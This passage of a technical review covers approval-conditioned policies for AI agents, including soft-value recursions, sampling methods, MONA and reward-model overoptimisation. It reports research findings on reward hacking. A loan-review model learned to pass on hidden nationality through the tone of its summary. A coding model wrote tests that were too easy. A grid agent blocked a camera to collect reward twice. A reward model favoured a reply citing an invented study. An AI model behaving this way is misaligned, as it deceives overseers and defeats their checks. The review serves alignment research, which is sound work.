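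Rana and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and on a robot arm that had to reach a target while keeping its joints in positions that allow easy movement. They used the combined distribution to explore during training. The learned policy eventually improved on the hand-written controller's score by 116% in navigation and 282% in reaching. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the controller improved on it by 21% in navigation and failed to learn the reaching task. In one navigation experiment, the combined system completed its training without a collision, while each of the other methods that used the controller had several.

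The researchers then moved the systems from simulation to real robots without further training. On two routes through a cluttered office, the learned policy alone crashed on both. The controller took 274 and 277 seconds, and the combination took 135 and 117 seconds. The arm reached its target 98.2% of the time with either the controller or the combination, but 78.6% of the time with the learned policy alone. The combination also kept the joints in better positions than the controller did.

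The method depends on the default being safe. A simpler controller that headed straight for the goal still helped the robot learn, but it ran into obstacles. The developer also has to choose the controller's standard deviation by hand, and in navigation, values that were too small or too large prevented any learning. Early in training, the networks sometimes gave similar outputs before they had learned much, which made the policy look more certain than it was. Averaging can also be dangerous when the controller and the learned policy are both confident. If one would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the combined action may drive the robot straight into it.

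## Decisions that take many steps

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many actions, and each one changes the situation for the next. A developer can extend the approval rule to such tasks either by applying it separately at each step, using only the approval probability of that step's action, or by conditioning on the overseer approving of the whole course of action.

Suppose a delivery robot can go left or right around an obstacle, and its default policy picks each route half the time. The overseer likes the left turn, but it leads to a crowded corridor where the robot usually does something the overseer dislikes.

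| Route | Default | Approval now | Approval later | Approval of both | Step-by-step rule | Full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The step-by-step rule picks left 56% of the time, because it uses only the first two columns of numbers. The full posterior picks left 30% of the time. Under the default, the overseer approves of both steps 45% of the time. The full posterior's choice of route raises this to 52%, but the step-by-step rule's choice lowers it to 43%. So the step-by-step rule can reduce approval of two decisions in a row, even though it can't reduce approval of a single decision.

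### Working backwards from the last step

To compute the full posterior, let h_t(s) be the probability that the overseer approves of everything from step t onwards, if the system is in situation s and follows the default policy from there. After the last step, T, there is nothing left to approve, so h_{T+1} = 1. Each earlier value follows from the one after it:

q_t(s,a) = g(s,a) × Σ p(s′|s,a) × h_{t+1}(s′)

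h_t(s) = Σ π0(a|s) × q_t(s,a)

Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′. The first line gives the probability that the overseer approves of action a and of everything after it, assuming that the verdict on each step depends only on that step's situation and action. The second line averages this over the default policy's actions. At the last step, h is just the approval rate Z. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior policy:

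π_t(a|s) = π0(a|s) × q_t(s,a) / h_t(s)

If g is accurate, this policy is at least as likely as the default to get complete approval. At every step it raises the average of q or leaves it unchanged, for the same reason that a single update can't lower the approval rate.

Levine calls h and q backward messages, because they carry information from later steps to earlier ones. Their logarithms, V = ln h and Q = ln q, are known as soft values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the expected future reward if the agent always takes the best action. The soft value replaces this maximum with a smoother average, which at temperature β is

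V(s) = β × ln Σ π0(a|s) × e^(Q(s,a)/β)

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the soft value ranges from the default policy's average reward, when β is very large, to the highest available reward, when β approaches zero. *PITA* (2025) applies soft values to language models and proves, by induction from the last step, that they give the best policy for the KL-regularised objective over a whole sequence.

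For a language model, each action is a token, and the next situation is the text so far with that token added. If the overseer judges only the finished reply, h is the probability that the overseer would approve if the default model completed it. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* shows that the posterior multiplies each token's default probability by the value of h after the token, divided by the value of h before it. If a token raises the chance of approval from 50% to 60%, it becomes 1.2 times as likely as under the default model.

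When these factors are multiplied over a whole reply, nearly all of their terms cancel, leaving the approval probability of the finished reply divided by the approval rate at the start. Choosing tokens one at a time in this way therefore gives exactly the posterior over whole replies.

Because h is an average over what the default policy would do, a developer can estimate it by sampling. If the default model completes a reply 100 times and the overseer approves of 45 completions, h is about 0.45. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses sampling in this way to estimate the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective before any training. Sampling gives a poor estimate of h when approval is rare. If the overseer would approve of one completion in 10,000, about 90% of batches of 1,000 samples would contain no approved completion.

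### Who makes the later choices?

The recursion computes h as if the default policy will make all the later choices, but the posterior policy will make them. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, call this mismatch incoherence. Improving the underlying model's predictions doesn't remove it.

One example is a mountain race in which a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest path. The ridge later forks, with one branch leading to certain success and the other to a chasm. Either branch of the forest path gives a 75% chance of success. The default policy chooses at random everywhere, so it succeeds half the time on the ridge and 75% of the time in the forest. Conditioning on success therefore makes the runner choose the ridge only 40% of the time. But a runner who follows the conditioned policy always takes the correct branch at the fork,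 so choosing the ridge would guarantee success.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the objective. Always taking the correct branch turns a 50/50 choice into a certainty, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from the default. With β = 1, the posterior is the best policy when that divergence is penalised, and it avoids the ridge partly because success there requires a larger departure from the default. Someone who cares only about winning has no reason to include the penalty. Avoiding the ridge may still be useful if a trained network only approximates the posterior and sometimes takes the wrong branch.

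Retraining the policy on its own conditioned behaviour removes the incoherence. After two rounds the runner takes the ridge 47% of the time, and after ten rounds 90%. Karwowski and Douglas prove that when each action's outcome is certain, k rounds of conditioning have the same effect on a whole sequence as dividing the temperature by k. If the default gives every action some probability, the policy approaches the one with the highest return with more rounds. This extends the earlier result for single decisions and has the same drawback, that each round also compounds any error in the approval model.

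Other researchers had found in earlier experiments that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the actions that look best under random play are also best under optimal play, and to fail otherwise. Conditioning on success has the same weakness on its first round, which Karwowski and Douglas also suggest may explain the finding. This connection is still a conjecture, and their own numerical checks used only toy problems.

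### Optimism about luck

When outcomes depend partly on chance, conditioning on success changes beliefs about the world as well as about the agent's actions. Suppose a gamble leads, at even odds, to an outcome with approval probability 1.0 or 0.01, while a safe action always has approval probability 0.4. The default policy picks each action half the time.

| | Gamble | Safe action | Chance of gambling |
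|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 0.505 | 0.400 | 56% |
| Average log-approval | −2.30 | −0.92 | 20% |

The recursion averages approval, which favours the gamble. Of the approved gambles, 99% had the good outcome, so under the posterior over whole courses of action the gamble almost always turns out well, even though a policy can change how often the agent gambles but not the odds of a good outcome.

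Levine warns that the resulting policies can take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. In *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) describe an agent walking near a cliff in gusty wind. At each windy square, the wind has a 35% chance of blowing the agent left, a 35% chance of blowing it down and a 30% chance of leaving it on course. The policy from conditioning on success badly underestimates how often the agent will fall.

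Levine's remedy is to hold the world's behaviour fixed. Instead of accepting the full posterior, one looks for the closest distribution to it in which actions have their true probabilities of leading to each outcome. This is a form of variational inference, and it changes the recursion to

Q(s,a) = ln g(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) × V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ π0(a|s) × e^(Q(s,a))

The first line now averages the soft values of the possible next situations, whereas the original recursion averaged their exponentials. The policy, π0 × e^(Q−V), maximises expected total log-approval minus the KL divergence from the default. For the gamble, e^(−2.30) is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the safe action, which gives the 20% in the table. The two recursions agree when outcomes are certain, as they are when a language model adds a token.

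Arriojas and colleagues get the same policy from ordinary conditioning by replacing the model of the world with a more pessimistic one and adjusting the rewards to match. They choose the pessimistic model so that conditioning on success restores the true probabilities. In the gamble, this model would give the good outcome a probability of about 1%, and conditioning on approval would bring it back to 50%.

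The gamble is a better choice than the cautious version if the aim is to win approval as often as possible, as with single decisions. The average of logarithms can also be far too strict. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to something the overseer would never approve of, its average log-approval is minus infinity, and the policy never takes it. Average approval can be too lenient, because it counts a rejected disaster as zero, the same as a rejected typing error.

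### Small departures add up

The limits on a single update compound over a sequence. If the default policy's approval rate is 0.9 in every situation, the step-by-step rule can make an action at most 1.11 times as likely, and the divergence is at most 0.105 nats. Over 100 steps, the ratios multiply and the divergences add, so a sequence of actions can become about 37,600 times as likely, and the total divergence can reach 10.5 nats.

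The full posterior has the same limits if it requires approval at all 100 steps, because the default policy would be approved at every step only about once in 37,600 attempts. If the overseer instead judges the whole sequence of actions once, and approves 45% of the default policy's sequences, no sequence can become more than 2.2 times as likely as it was under the default policy. The limit depends on how much approval the developer requires, and the length of the task matters only if every step needs its own approval. A single verdict gives a tighter limit, but the overseer then has to spot a problem anywhere in the sequence.

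Errors in the approval model also compound. If the model overestimates the probability of approval by 5% at each step of a 100-step course of action, it overestimates the probability of approval for all 100 steps by a factor of about 130.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a large shift of this kind in agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They measured the surprise of each action, meaning how unlikely it was under the base model, in runs from trained agents and from the base models they started as. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the average surprise was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's, and the two distributions overlapped substantially.

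The two models differed far more over whole runs than on single actions. The researchers added up the log-ratios between the models' probabilities over each successful run, and the total was about 228 for the trained agent's runs and 26 for the base model's. A log-ratio of 228 means that the trained agent was about 10^99 times as likely as the base model to produce the run. The single-action and whole-run measurements aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only actions and the second also includes the agent's written reasoning. Even so, someone who checked one action at a time could easily miss the change.

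The trained agents were better at recovering from mistakes, but better choices at each step don't explain their success. When Zhu and colleagues gave a trained 4-billion-parameter model and its base model the same situations, the trained model chose better on only 46.8% of coding steps and 42.8% of steps in a grid game called FrozenLake. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model made the better next move about two-thirds of the time in both tasks. It went on to finish 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The trained agents' advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when they had only a few steps to finish. This is a concern for tasks such as database work, where an agent may not be able to undo a mistake.

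### Overseers who look ahead

An overseer who can foresee an action's consequences can take them into account when judging it. In the robot example, such an overseer would give the left turn an approval probability of 0.27 instead of 0.9, and the right turn 0.63. The rule for a single decision would then pick left 30% of the time, without any recursion.

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, proposed in 2014 that developers build agents around judgements of this kind. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences. Unlike the posterior policy, Arthur has no default policy to stay near.

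The weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits how good the decisions can be. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move but Hugh can't see the point of it, Arthur won't play it. Christiano answers that Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude after several hours with powerful computers and many assistants, so Hugh doesn't have to actually rate every action. He adds that earlier approval-directed agents can help Hugh judge later ones.

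Some researchers have objected that it is easier to learn people's goals than to learn which actions they would approve of. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano replies that an agent can do both. It can infer the overseer's goals from observed behaviour, use them to predict approval, and depart from those goals when it expects the overseer to object.

Ratings can also lead to bad decisions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should rate risky driving badly even when the bridge holds, and penalise a collapse much more than needless caution.

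For an agent that takes the top-rated action, the second suggestion can be enough. If needless waiting is rated 0.995 and a collapse is rated 0, waiting has a slightly higher expected rating than driving. But the posterior policy would hardly change, because it multiplies the default probabilities by two nearly equal numbers. A developer using the posterior policy would need the first suggestion, with a low approval probability assigned to taking the risk at all.

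*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), turned foresighted approval into a training method. Training rewards each action only for its immediate result and for the overseer's estimate of its future usefulness. Later rewards don't count, so training gives the agent no reason to set up a later opportunity to cheat, even if the overseer wouldn't notice the cheating.

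In one experiment, a language model reviewed loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, it didn't learn to pass on the nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing it.

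In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA, the model got lower measured rewards but wrote programs that did better on tests it hadn't written.

The source of the foresight matters a lot. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The hidden use of nationality returned, because the frozen model responded to the tone of the summary. The backward recursion could have a similar problem, since estimating h by sampling the default policy's completions is much the same method. If the final verdict has a weakness that the default policy sometimes exploits, h will favour early actions that lead to exploiting it.

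According to Farquhar and colleagues, the safest source of approval is an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves. It is also the most restrictive, since the agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, basing approval on actual outcomes makes the method equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

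MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and it still rewards actions that mislead the overseer about their consequences. Using it also means giving up good strategies that the overseer can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder. The researchers don't recommend it for 2025 systems.

A learned approval model can also prevent cheating without producing the intended behaviour. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used one of the original test environments, a grid in which an agent can block a camera and then collect a reward twice. In the published results, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary reinforcement learning. With MONA and exact approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced exact approval with two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the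 other cheating, and used the difference between their probabilities as the reward. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may have avoided cheating mainly because it had learned to do very little.

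## Sampling from the posterior or training a model to match it

With four possible actions, a program can compute the posterior by multiplying each action's default probability by its probability of approval and rescaling the results. A language model has too many possible replies for that. A developer can either leave the default model unchanged and do extra computation each time the system acts, or train a new model to imitate the posterior, which takes more computation at the start but less for each reply.

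### Rejection sampling

The exact method needs only a default policy to draw from and an approval model to score the draws. The system draws an action a from π0, computes g(s,a) and accepts the action with that probability. If it rejects the action, it draws again.

In any one round, the system draws and accepts action a with probability π0(a|s) × g(s,a), and it rejects whatever it drew with probability 1 − Z(s). It may return a in the first round, or in the second round after one rejection, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

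π0(a|s) × g(s,a) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = π0(a|s) × g(s,a) / Z(s)

because the series in brackets sums to 1/Z. The right-hand side is the posterior, and the average number of draws is also 1/Z.

The email assistant needs 1.3 draws on average. If the overseer approves of only one action in a thousand, the average is 1,000, and the system needs more than 3,000 draws about 5% of the time. The average is 1/Z, and the posterior can make an action at most 1/Z times as likely as it is under the default. So if the posterior makes some action a thousand times as likely, sampling takes at least a thousand draws on average.

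Lower temperatures also require more draws. The system then accepts an action with probability g^(1/β), so the email assistant needs 6.9 draws on average at β = 0.1 and 31 at β = 0.05. With a raw reward r, the developer has to find an upper limit B on the reward, and the system accepts an action with probability e^((r − B)/β). Setting B one point too high at β = 0.1 multiplies the average number of draws by e^10, about 22,000.

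### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling fixes the amount of computation in advance. The system draws n replies from the default policy, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Only the ranking matters, so the margin between the top reply and the others has no effect on the choice.

| Policy | Draft | Ask | Send or delete | Approval rate | KL from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
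| Posterior | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.806 | 0.03 |
| Best of 2 | 0.630 | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.831 | 0.12 |
| Best of 4 | 0.410 | 0.590 | 0.0001 | 0.859 | 0.42 |
| Best of 16 | 0.028 | 0.972 | under 0.0001 | 0.897 | 1.45 |

With 16 draws, the assistant nearly always asks a question, because questions score highest and at least one draw is usually a question. If the approval model wrongly ranked deletion first, best-of-16 would delete 15% of threads, while sampling from the posterior would delete about 1.3%.

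Researchers often report the KL divergence of best-of-n from a formula:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats. The derivation assigns each draw a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. Under the default policy u is uniform, while the highest of n draws has density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average log of that density over the highest draw, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n.

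The derivation assumes that the system never draws the same reply twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although several earlier papers had treated it as exact. In its example, a model gives one of two replies with equal probability. As n grows, best-of-n gives the better reply nearly every time, so its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The formula also overstates the email assistant's divergence, which is 1.45 nats for n = 16 and can never exceed 1.61.

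For long replies the formula is usually accurate. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely reply. If no reply has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. They also show that the chosen reply outscores a fresh reply from the default policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16. This win rate is based only on the score, and true quality can fall when n is large.

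### Choosing at random among the candidates

Best-of-n comes closer to the posterior if the system picks one of the n replies at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/β). With the log-approval reward and β = 1, these probabilities are proportional to g. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this method. The method becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero and returns to the default policy as β grows.

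For a fixed β, the result approaches the KL-regularised solution as n grows. The divergence of the exact solution π* from the sampler's distribution π_n satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_n) ≤ ln(1 + c/n)

where c is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of e^(r/β) to its mean, under the default policy. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the paper proves that no better rate is possible in general. For the email assistant, c is 0.050, the same number that gave the relative gain from one update. Four candidates therefore bring the sampler within about 0.012 nats of the posterior.

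The guarantee gets much weaker at low temperatures. For rewards between 0 and 1, three candidates are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats at β = 1, but guaranteeing the same bound at β = 0.1 takes about 55,000. Rare approval is also a problem, because soft best-of-n returns one of its n candidates even if all of them are poor, whereas rejection sampling keeps drawing until it accepts one.

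### Guided decoding

All these methods score a reply only after it is finished, even when the first sentence has already made it bad. Guided decoding steers the model as it writes, which requires a second network to estimate from an unfinished reply how good the finished one will be.

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained such a network in two ways. In the first, the default model finished many replies, and the network learned to predict each reply's final reward from every partial version of it. In the second, the network learned to match its estimate for a partial reply to the average of its estimates after one more token. At each step, the system multiplies the default probability of each possible next token by an exponential of the estimated value, rescales the results to sum to one, and samples a token.

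Even if the network makes no errors, the result differs from the posterior over whole replies, because the network estimates the average reward, while the posterior depends on the soft value. For example, an opening might have the same prospects as the earlier gamble, with even odds of an approval probability of 1.0 or 0.01. Averaging log-approval gives this opening a weight of 0.1 instead of the posterior's 0.505. The weight of 0.1 is too low because guidance would also steer the later tokens toward the good ending.

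Mudgal and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation. It draws several blocks of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the highest estimated value and continues from there. In a test where the reward was the length of the reply, drawing six blocks at a time gave about the same length and estimated KL divergence as best-of-50. The user also waits for only one block at a time, instead of for 50 complete replies. Unfinished text is harder to judge, though. On held-out human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, the value networks scored the preferred reply higher 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

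### Sequential Monte Carlo

Guided decoding writes one reply and cannot recover if an error in the value network leads to a poor choice of token. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapts sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical method, to develop many partial replies together. After each token, the system weights every partial reply by how much its estimated chance of approval has changed, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, copying promising replies and dropping poor ones.

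Suppose four opening phrases have estimated approval probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The next set of four contains, on average, two copies of the first phrase, one of the second, 0.67 of the third and 0.33 of the fourth. The ideal estimate is h from the backward recursion, which is the probability that the overseer would approve if the default model finished the reply.

At the last step, the weights use the approval probability of the finished reply, which corrects for earlier errors in the estimates. With enough partial replies, the output approaches the true posterior even if the estimates are poor, but poor estimates can greatly increase the number needed. If the system uses only a few partial replies, it may also copy one that received a high weight early on so often that all the finished replies begin in the same way.

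The weights also give an estimate of Z, which Zhao and colleagues use to check other methods. They compute a lower bound on ln Z from ordinary runs, and an upper bound when they have at least one exact sample from the posterior. The gap between the bounds is an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences between the sampler and the posterior in both directions. A developer can use the gap to check whether a trained model has stopped producing some kinds of approved reply.

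### Cheaper rejection

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies rejection sampling to each step of generation, mostly in diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it repeatedly. At each step, the system proposes a refinement and accepts it with a probability that depends on the refinement's estimated soft value. Exact rejection sampling compares that value with the highest value possible anywhere, so it rejects nearly everything when the values reachable from the current state are much lower. Madhow and colleagues instead train a baseline that predicts how high the value is likely to be from the current state, and compare the refinement's value with that. Sampling is slightly inaccurate whenever a value exceeds the baseline, and the developer chooses how often to allow this.

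In a two-dimensional test where the default model obtained the reward about once in 1,000 attempts, stepwise rejection sampling used 12.5 times as many queries as the new method, and best-of-n used seven times as many for comparable results. With LLaDA, a diffusion language model, the reduction relative to best-of-n was smaller, at 20% to 40%. One task was to write three sentences beginning with A, B and C. At the lowest temperature tested, the new method met about 92% of the requirements with 1.6 times the computation of an unguided reply, while stepwise rejection did equally well with 12.6 times. These figures exclude training the value network, so the reductions matter most to a developer who will use the network many times.

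### Fitting a model to reweighted samples

A developer who expects millions of requests may prefer to do the extra computation once, by training a model whose ordinary output already follows the posterior. The simplest method is reward-weighted regression. The developer samples actions from the default policy, weights each in proportion to its approval probability, and trains a new model to reproduce the weighted sample. If 10,000 actions sampled from the email assistant include 7,000 drafts and 100 deletions, the drafts count as 5,600 actions and the deletions as two.

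Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*, present this as expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. The expectation step finds the posterior, π0 × g/Z. The maximisation step then looks for the policy π, among those the network can represent, with the highest value of

Σ π0(a|s) × ( g(s,a)/Z(s) ) × ln π(a|s)

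This is the same as minimising KL(posterior ‖ π), because the rest of that divergence doesn't depend on π. The developer can then make the new policy the reference and repeat both steps, though repeating them with the same approval model compounds that model's errors.

Several successors in robotics and game-playing weight actions differently. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) draws several actions in each situation and weights each by the exponential of its estimated long-term value. Advantage-weighted regression uses the exponential of the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy usually does in that situation.

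If the developer has only yes-or-no verdicts, the weights become 1 and 0, and the model learns from approved actions alone. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also use the rejected actions. They write g as 1 − (1 − g), which splits the objective into one part that lowers the probability of rejected actions and another that keeps the new policy close to the default. Without the second part, the model could satisfy the objective by moving its probability to gibberish.

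### The two directions of fitting

If a network could match the posterior exactly, the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence would not affect the result. Real networks only approximate it, so the order determines which errors they make.

Policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, draws replies from the current policy and raises or lowers their probabilities according to reward. With the KL penalty, it minimises KL(policy ‖ target). Reward-weighted regression and distribution matching instead minimise KL(target ‖ policy).

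Suppose a model writes proofs and a checker approves only correct ones. The filtered target assigns 90% probability to a common correct proof and 10% to a rare one.

| Policy | KL(policy ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the common proof | 0.105 | infinite |
| Keeps both proofs in proportion, but is wrong 20% of the time | infinite | 0.223 |

In the first direction, the penalty is small for forgetting the rare proof and infinite for producing any wrong proof. The penalties are reversed in the second direction, so researchers call the first "mode-seeking" and the second "mass-covering". In practice, neural networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, and approval is rarely impossible, so the infinite penalties become large finite ones.

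Policy-gradient training also has difficulty with rare actions. Once the policy almost never produces the rare proof, the proof almost never appears in the training samples, so there is little chance to raise its probability again. Distribution matching weights the update for each sampled reply by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the policy, minus 1. If the target gives a proof 10% of the time and the policy gives it 2% of the time, the weight is 10/2 − 1, or 4. If the policy already gives it 15% of the time, the weight is −0.33.

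This correction makes the updates noisy, because a few rare replies can have very large weights. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models, treats exact fitting in the mass-covering direction as intractable, since it requires samples from the target. The paper instead draws a group of replies from the policy and trains the policy so that their relative probabilities match those under the target.

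Pandey and colleagues blame noise for the limited use of distribution matching in training from human feedback, and they designed their BRAIn method to reduce that noise. It draws a batch of replies from a recent version of the model, weights them to represent the posterior, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Alone, these weights would raise the probability of every reply in the batch, good or bad. BRAIn therefore subtracts a second set of weights that represents the current model. If a batch contains two replies from the default policy with approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the first set of weights is 0.75 and 0.25. At the start of training the second set is 0.5 and 0.5, so the updates have weights of +0.25 and −0.25. Pandey and colleagues report that this subtraction greatly improved the results. They also report that, on summarisation and dialogue, BRAIn outperformed direct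 preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

### What happens to rare proofs

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a frequent problem with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Training often makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but less likely to succeed when it has many attempts. Mathematicians and programmers who can check answers automatically may care more about success over many attempts.

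Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested whether the direction of fitting explains this. They used a family of divergences whose parameter α gives the mass-covering direction at 0 and the mode-seeking direction at 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and tested it on 200 others.

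A model trained with GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, without a KL penalty did much better than the original model on a single attempt, but the original model did better when each had 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. Training with α = 0.25 gave the best results over 256 attempts and still improved single attempts. Training with α = 0.999 behaved much like GRPO. It made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but the model could no longer solve some hard ones within 256 attempts.

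The direction of the divergence explains only part of the loss. GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also kept nearly all the hard problems solvable, so leaving out the penalty caused some of it. Covering the target faithfully won't help if a low β has left little variety in it, which is the problem *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* identified. Kruszewski and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, and they can't yet tell whether α changes the best policy the network can reach or only the path that training takes.

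Training in the mass-covering direction can leave some probability on actions the overseer would reject, which is a drawback for an assistant that can delete email. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence to a constraint could be a concern outside mathematics. A developer can address this by combining training with rejection. The policy in the table that is wrong 20% of the time keeps both correct proofs in proportion, so redrawing whenever its output is wrong gives exactly the filtered target and takes an average of 1.25 draws per proof.

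### Learning from the winners

Many of these methods are hard to apply to agents that work in live systems. GRPO, for example, compares several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, but an agent investigating a security incident may be unable to restore the system and try again.

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, adapt the cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique from the 1990s. The original method draws a batch of candidates, keeps the best fraction, refits the model to those and repeats. *Follow the Winners* stores runs from recent versions of the agent, repeatedly draws small groups from the store and trains on the best few in each group. If it keeps three runs out of every six, even the best run in the store gets only twice the average weight, so one lucky result can't dominate an update. Keeping a single run from each group would amount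 to best-of-n sampling from the store.

The method matched GRPO and another standard algorithm, PPO, on the puzzle game Sokoban, and matched published results on question-answering with a search engine. It needed neither repeated attempts from the same state nor the second network that PPO uses to predict reward. Because it uses ranks, it doesn't target the approval posterior, and it somewhat favours risky behaviour. A gamble that succeeds by luck ranks at the top of its group, and training then makes the gamble more common. De Vries and colleagues show that the developer can control the size of this effect by changing the fraction of runs kept.

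A similar cycle can run without training. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to a language model's internal activations just before its final layer. It weights each reply by its exponentiated reward, with a correction for how the noise was drawn, and centres the next round of noise on the weighted average. This method reached higher rewards than best-of-n for the same number of samples. But the noise always has a bell-shaped distribution, which may fit badly when there are several different good replies.

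### Searching for bad outputs

The same inference can be used to search for the replies an overseer would least like. Policy-gradient training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces bad replies less often and learns less about them, so a failure that occurs once in a million replies may never appear in training. Over billions of user requests, it would still occur thousands of times.

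*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to produce bad replies. The target for this model is the current policy multiplied by e^(−r/β), which favours low-reward replies that the policy might plausibly give. The second model is fitted in the mass-covering direction so that it finds as many kinds of bad reply as possible. The main model then trains on ordinary reward while also lowering the probability of the replies the second model finds.

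In a small test, a language model completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. The new method, RePULSe, kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. Each RePULSe training step takes about twice as much computation, so the main comparisons gave it half as many updates as the other methods. RePULSe can suppress only replies that the reward model scores badly, so it would miss a harmful reply with a high score.

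## Overoptimisation when the approval model is wrong

Developers usually test a reward model on outputs from the default policy. Training then moves the policy toward the highest-scoring outputs, which may be so rare under the default that the test included none of them.

Suppose a reward model scores ordinary replies perfectly, and their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One reply in 1,000 cites an invented study. Its true quality is −3, but the reward model scores it above every ordinary reply. A developer who checked 300 random replies would probably see none that cite an invented study. Best-of-n sampling returns such a reply whenever at least one is among the n draws.

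| Draws | KL from default (nats) | Chance of an invented study | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | −0.70 |

The average score rises with every extra draw. The first hundred draws also improve the actual quality of the chosen reply, but with 1,000 draws the chosen reply is worse on average than an ordinary reply from the default policy.

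### The 2022 experiments

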